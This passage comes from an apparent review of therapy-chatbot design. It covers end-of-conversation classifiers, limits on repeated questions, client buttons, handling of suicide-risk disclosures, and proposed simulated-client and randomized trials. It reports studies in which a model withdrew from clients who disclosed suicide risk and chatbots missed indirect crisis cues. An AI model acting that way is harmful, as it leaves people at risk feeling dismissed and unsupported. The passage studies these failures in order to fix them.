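2. It writes a brief explanation of whether the conversation is ending, including whether the client has explicitly ended it or is only finishing a topic.
3. It outputs "True" if the conversation is definitely ending and "False" otherwise.
4. After "True", the system instructs the counsellor to summarise the conversation and ask whether the client wants to continue.
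5. If the client does, the conversation resumes. Otherwise it ends.

According to the classifier's prompt, a client who doesn't want to discuss something may still want to talk, and a dismissive phrase may refer only to the topic. The prompt also tells the classifier not to treat the conversation as ending while the client has an unanswered question. If the client with the letters said, "I don't want to talk about my father today," the right output would be "False". A classifier that looks for farewell phrases can't distinguish between refusing a topic and ending the conversation.

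The question in step 4 makes a false alarm fairly harmless. Even if only a quarter of the alarms were right, as in the earlier calculation, clients who got a false alarm would see an unnecessary summary but could carry on. GPT-3.5 gave some of the students doing CBT exercises less choice when it tried to end their sessions early.

The design has two weaknesses. First, it detects that a client is finishing with a topic but does not act on this. After "False", the counsellor is not told to avoid the subject of the father, so it may ask about him in the next reply. The same classifier could output whether the client wants to stop the questions, the topic, the exercise or the session. Second, a client who plainly says goodbye still has to say whether they want to continue. The agent could ask this only when the client's intention is unclear.

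Ali and colleagues tested MIBot on 106 smokers whom they recruited and paid online. Each had one conversation with it, with a median length of 19 minutes. Participants rated their confidence that they could quit on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. About 60% became more confident, 28% stayed the same, and the rest lost confidence.

The study had no control group, and the researchers had mostly selected people with low confidence. Such people tend to score higher the next time even without help, because some were having an unusually bad day when first measured, so the gain may overstate what MIBot achieved. When participants described MIBot in three words, the most common negative word was "repetitive", although only six people used it.

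The trial provides almost no evidence of how well the end classifier works. Every participant used a version that had it, and the results don't include how many endings it missed, how many false alarms it raised, or how often people chose to continue. Participants also had a paid survey to complete afterwards, so they may have ended their conversations differently from someone using the chatbot at home. A basic test would be easy to run because Ali and colleagues published both the classifier's prompt and the conversations. Researchers could label where each smoker seemed to want to end the conversation, run the classifier on the text up to each point, and count its errors.

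### Simpler controls

Asking permission is standard in motivational interviewing. MIBot's prompt required the chatbot to ask before giving advice or starting to plan, and an automatic coding system judged 98% of its utterances consistent with the method. But the trial tested the prompt only as a whole, so it can't show what asking permission contributed. Asking is probably most useful before a painful subject or an exercise. If the agent asked permission before every question, it would double the number of questions, and a deferential client would say yes every time.

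An agent also has to accept a refusal. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained a CBT questioning technique and encouraged it to reflect and normalise instead of offering solutions. In one conversation, a simulated client with post-traumatic stress disorder wasn't sure they were ready to talk. The prompted model replied, "Whenever you are ready," and didn't ask anything, while GPT-4 without the prompt asked another question.

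This is one example with a simulated client, and each conversation lasted only four rounds. Still, the same prompt made GPT-4 ask far more questions overall, in more than half of its replies to real clients' messages. So an agent that generally asks a lot can sometimes hold back at the right moment.

A proposed limit on consecutive questions would be easy to add to the tool method. After two turns of inquiry, the developer could remove the inquiry tool for one turn. This would break up long runs of questions but might not lower the overall rate, because the agent could still ask questions in two out of every three turns (66.7%), slightly more than the 64.4% that caused concern. Following each open question with two reflections, as SAMHSA recommends, would bring the rate down to about 33%.

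A rigid limit would also block useful questions. If the client with the letters says halfway through an exercise that something has gone wrong, the agent needs to ask what happened. The limit should at least make exceptions for safety, process checks and clarifying something the client has just asked. A limit also can't stop the agent from returning to an old question after a reflection. MYLO's rule against exact repeats failed for a similar reason.

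An agent could use process checks to find out whether its questions bother the client, but models seldom use them even when they are available. With the tools, the average rate of process checks rose only from 0.9% to 1.1% of turns in human sessions and from 0.6% to 1.3% in simulated ones, though these counts are unreliable. Developers who want the agent to check will probably need a separate rule that triggers it, for instance after several increasingly short replies from the client.

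Buttons labelled "fewer questions", "change the subject", "stop this exercise" and "finish" would make a client's wishes much clearer than a typed message like "Can we not do this?" The "finish" button could close the conversation without another message from the agent. A pause button would let a client think without getting a reminder or, with a voice agent, a reply after a second or two of silence.

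Buttons help only the clients who press them. A client who agrees to open a letter just to end the discussion may not press "stop this exercise" either. The agent would still need to watch for stop cues in the client's messages, and developers should not assume that a client who hasn't pressed anything wants to continue.

An agreed session length gives both sides an expected ending, as in ordinary therapy. The timer in the Spring Health pilot interrupted people, which is probably a poor way to do this. In a gentler version, the agent and client would agree on a rough length at the start, the agent would mention when a few minutes remain, and the client could finish early or go on. Researchers could easily compare this with a fixed timer and with no timer. They should count how many people felt cut off as well as how many stayed too long.

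### When the agent should not withdraw

All of these controls make it easier for an agent to stop asking questions or let the conversation end, which can be the wrong response to a client who has suicidal thoughts. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested the open model OLMo-2-32b with 43 volunteer mental health professionals and trainees. The volunteers played five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness, earlier self-harm or a previous suicide attempt. The volunteers put each disclosure in their own words and then judged the model's reply.

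Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the client to keep talking about the concern. Invitations became rarer as the number of disclosures grew. When the seventh message was about self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%).

Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and warn that it may make a person feel dismissed or stigmatised. "Withdrawal" is a little strong, because the model didn't refuse to talk. It almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek help, and it became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on. But only 41% of replies named a specific resource such as a crisis line. The model seems to have referred people elsewhere instead of continuing the conversation, when it could have done both.

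The study tested only one model, from 2025, and clinicians playing a part can't show how a person at risk would feel. The disclosures also followed a fixed order, so the fictional clients never reacted to the model's replies. The study still identified an error that a test of repetitive questioning would miss or even reward. A reply that expresses sympathy and recommends a professional but asks nothing would stay within any limit on questions.

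According to research that Judd and colleagues cite, asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Direct questions about risk should therefore be exempt from any limit on questions. If a client mentions suicidal thoughts and then says goodbye, the agent could ask once, directly, whether they are in danger now, name a specific source of help, and tell them they can come back to the conversation. It shouldn't use guilt or a series of new questions to keep the person talking, as some companion apps do. Clinicians would need to review this proposal.

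End classifiers create another danger because some expressions of suicidal thoughts sound like farewells. *TherapyProbe* includes the examples "I'm ready to go home" and "I want to sleep forever". A classifier that looks only for endings could label either one as a wish to finish, and the agent would then say goodbye to a client who may be suicidal. A check for suicide risk should therefore run before the end classifier acts, and it should be tested with indirect statements as well as direct ones. The three chatbots that Chandra and colleagues examined offered crisis resources in 85–92% of direct tests, but all three failed to recognise a crisis in some longer conversations where the client disclosed it indirectly.

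### What a better test would look like

A better test would give otherwise identical agents different controls and let every client leave at any time. *TherapyProbe* is a good starting point for the simulated part of this test. Its simulated client has hidden levels of distress, trust and readiness to disclose, which change after each reply. For example, a dismissive reply lowers trust and an empathic one raises it. At each turn, a search program chooses one of six strategies for the client, such as seeking validation, showing resistance or revealing a crisis. The program favors the kinds of conversation that have led to failures but still tries new ones. With the same computing budget, this search found 67 different failures, compared with 29 for random choices.

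None of the six strategies lets the simulated client leave, so it can lose all trust in the chatbot and still go on talking. Researchers could add strategies for leaving, refusing an exercise, changing the subject and giving shorter answers. They should also have the client privately record what it wants before writing each message, and show the agent only the message. The researchers would then know what the client wanted even when the cue was ambiguous.

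| Private wish | Possible message | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions | "Yeah. Suppose." | Reflects and asks nothing |
| A different subject | "Not my dad today." | Drops the father and doesn't return to him uninvited |
| No more of the exercise | "This is making it worse." | Stops the exercise at once |
| To leave | "Right, I'm off." | Says goodbye without a new question |
| To carry on | "Yeah. Suppose." | Keeps the session open |

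The first and last clients write the same thing but want different things, which tests whether an agent's response suits both. Some simulated clients should also disclose suicidal thoughts, directly or indirectly, including while saying goodbye. Clinicians would have to write separate criteria for these clients.

The main results would be the share of stop cues the agent missed, the share of ordinary messages it mistook for stop cues, and the number of further messages a client had to send before the agent complied. Researchers should report these separately for each kind of wish, and would need about 250 stop cues of each kind to estimate a detection rate of around 80% to within five percentage points. They should also use different LLMs for the client and the detector, since a model may be unusually good at recognising hints it generated itself.

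An automatic failure detector can help, but people need to check its results. The detector in *TherapyProbe* had an average F1 score of 0.71 and did worst on replies that gradually become mechanical, a problem close to repetitive questioning. The paper's search for failures also gave low weight to those that gradually erode trust, because it prioritised crises. A search for missed stop cues would need different weights.

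Simulated clients can reveal obvious faults before anyone is exposed to them, but they can't show whether real people benefit. To test benefit, researchers could randomly assign real clients to one of four versions of the same agent: with or without a control on questions, and with or without the buttons and an improved end classifier. Payment should not depend on how long people talk or whether they come back. After a session, participants could mark the transcript where they had wanted to stop something. They would remember imperfectly, but could still point out some wishes they never expressed in a message.

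The researchers should then compare symptoms and how many people return by choice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 50% to 60%, they would need about 390 people with a given control and 390 without it. If the two controls don't interfere with each other, the same 780 people could test both. A longer session shouldn't count as a success by itself, since a client who leaves after ten minutes may have got the help they wanted.

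The trial should have trained staff available during sessions and clear rules for when they step in. People with current suicidal thoughts should not be the first to try a new way of ending conversations. Researchers could begin with clinicians playing clients, as Judd and colleagues did, but let the clinicians respond freely to the agent and end the session when their character would.
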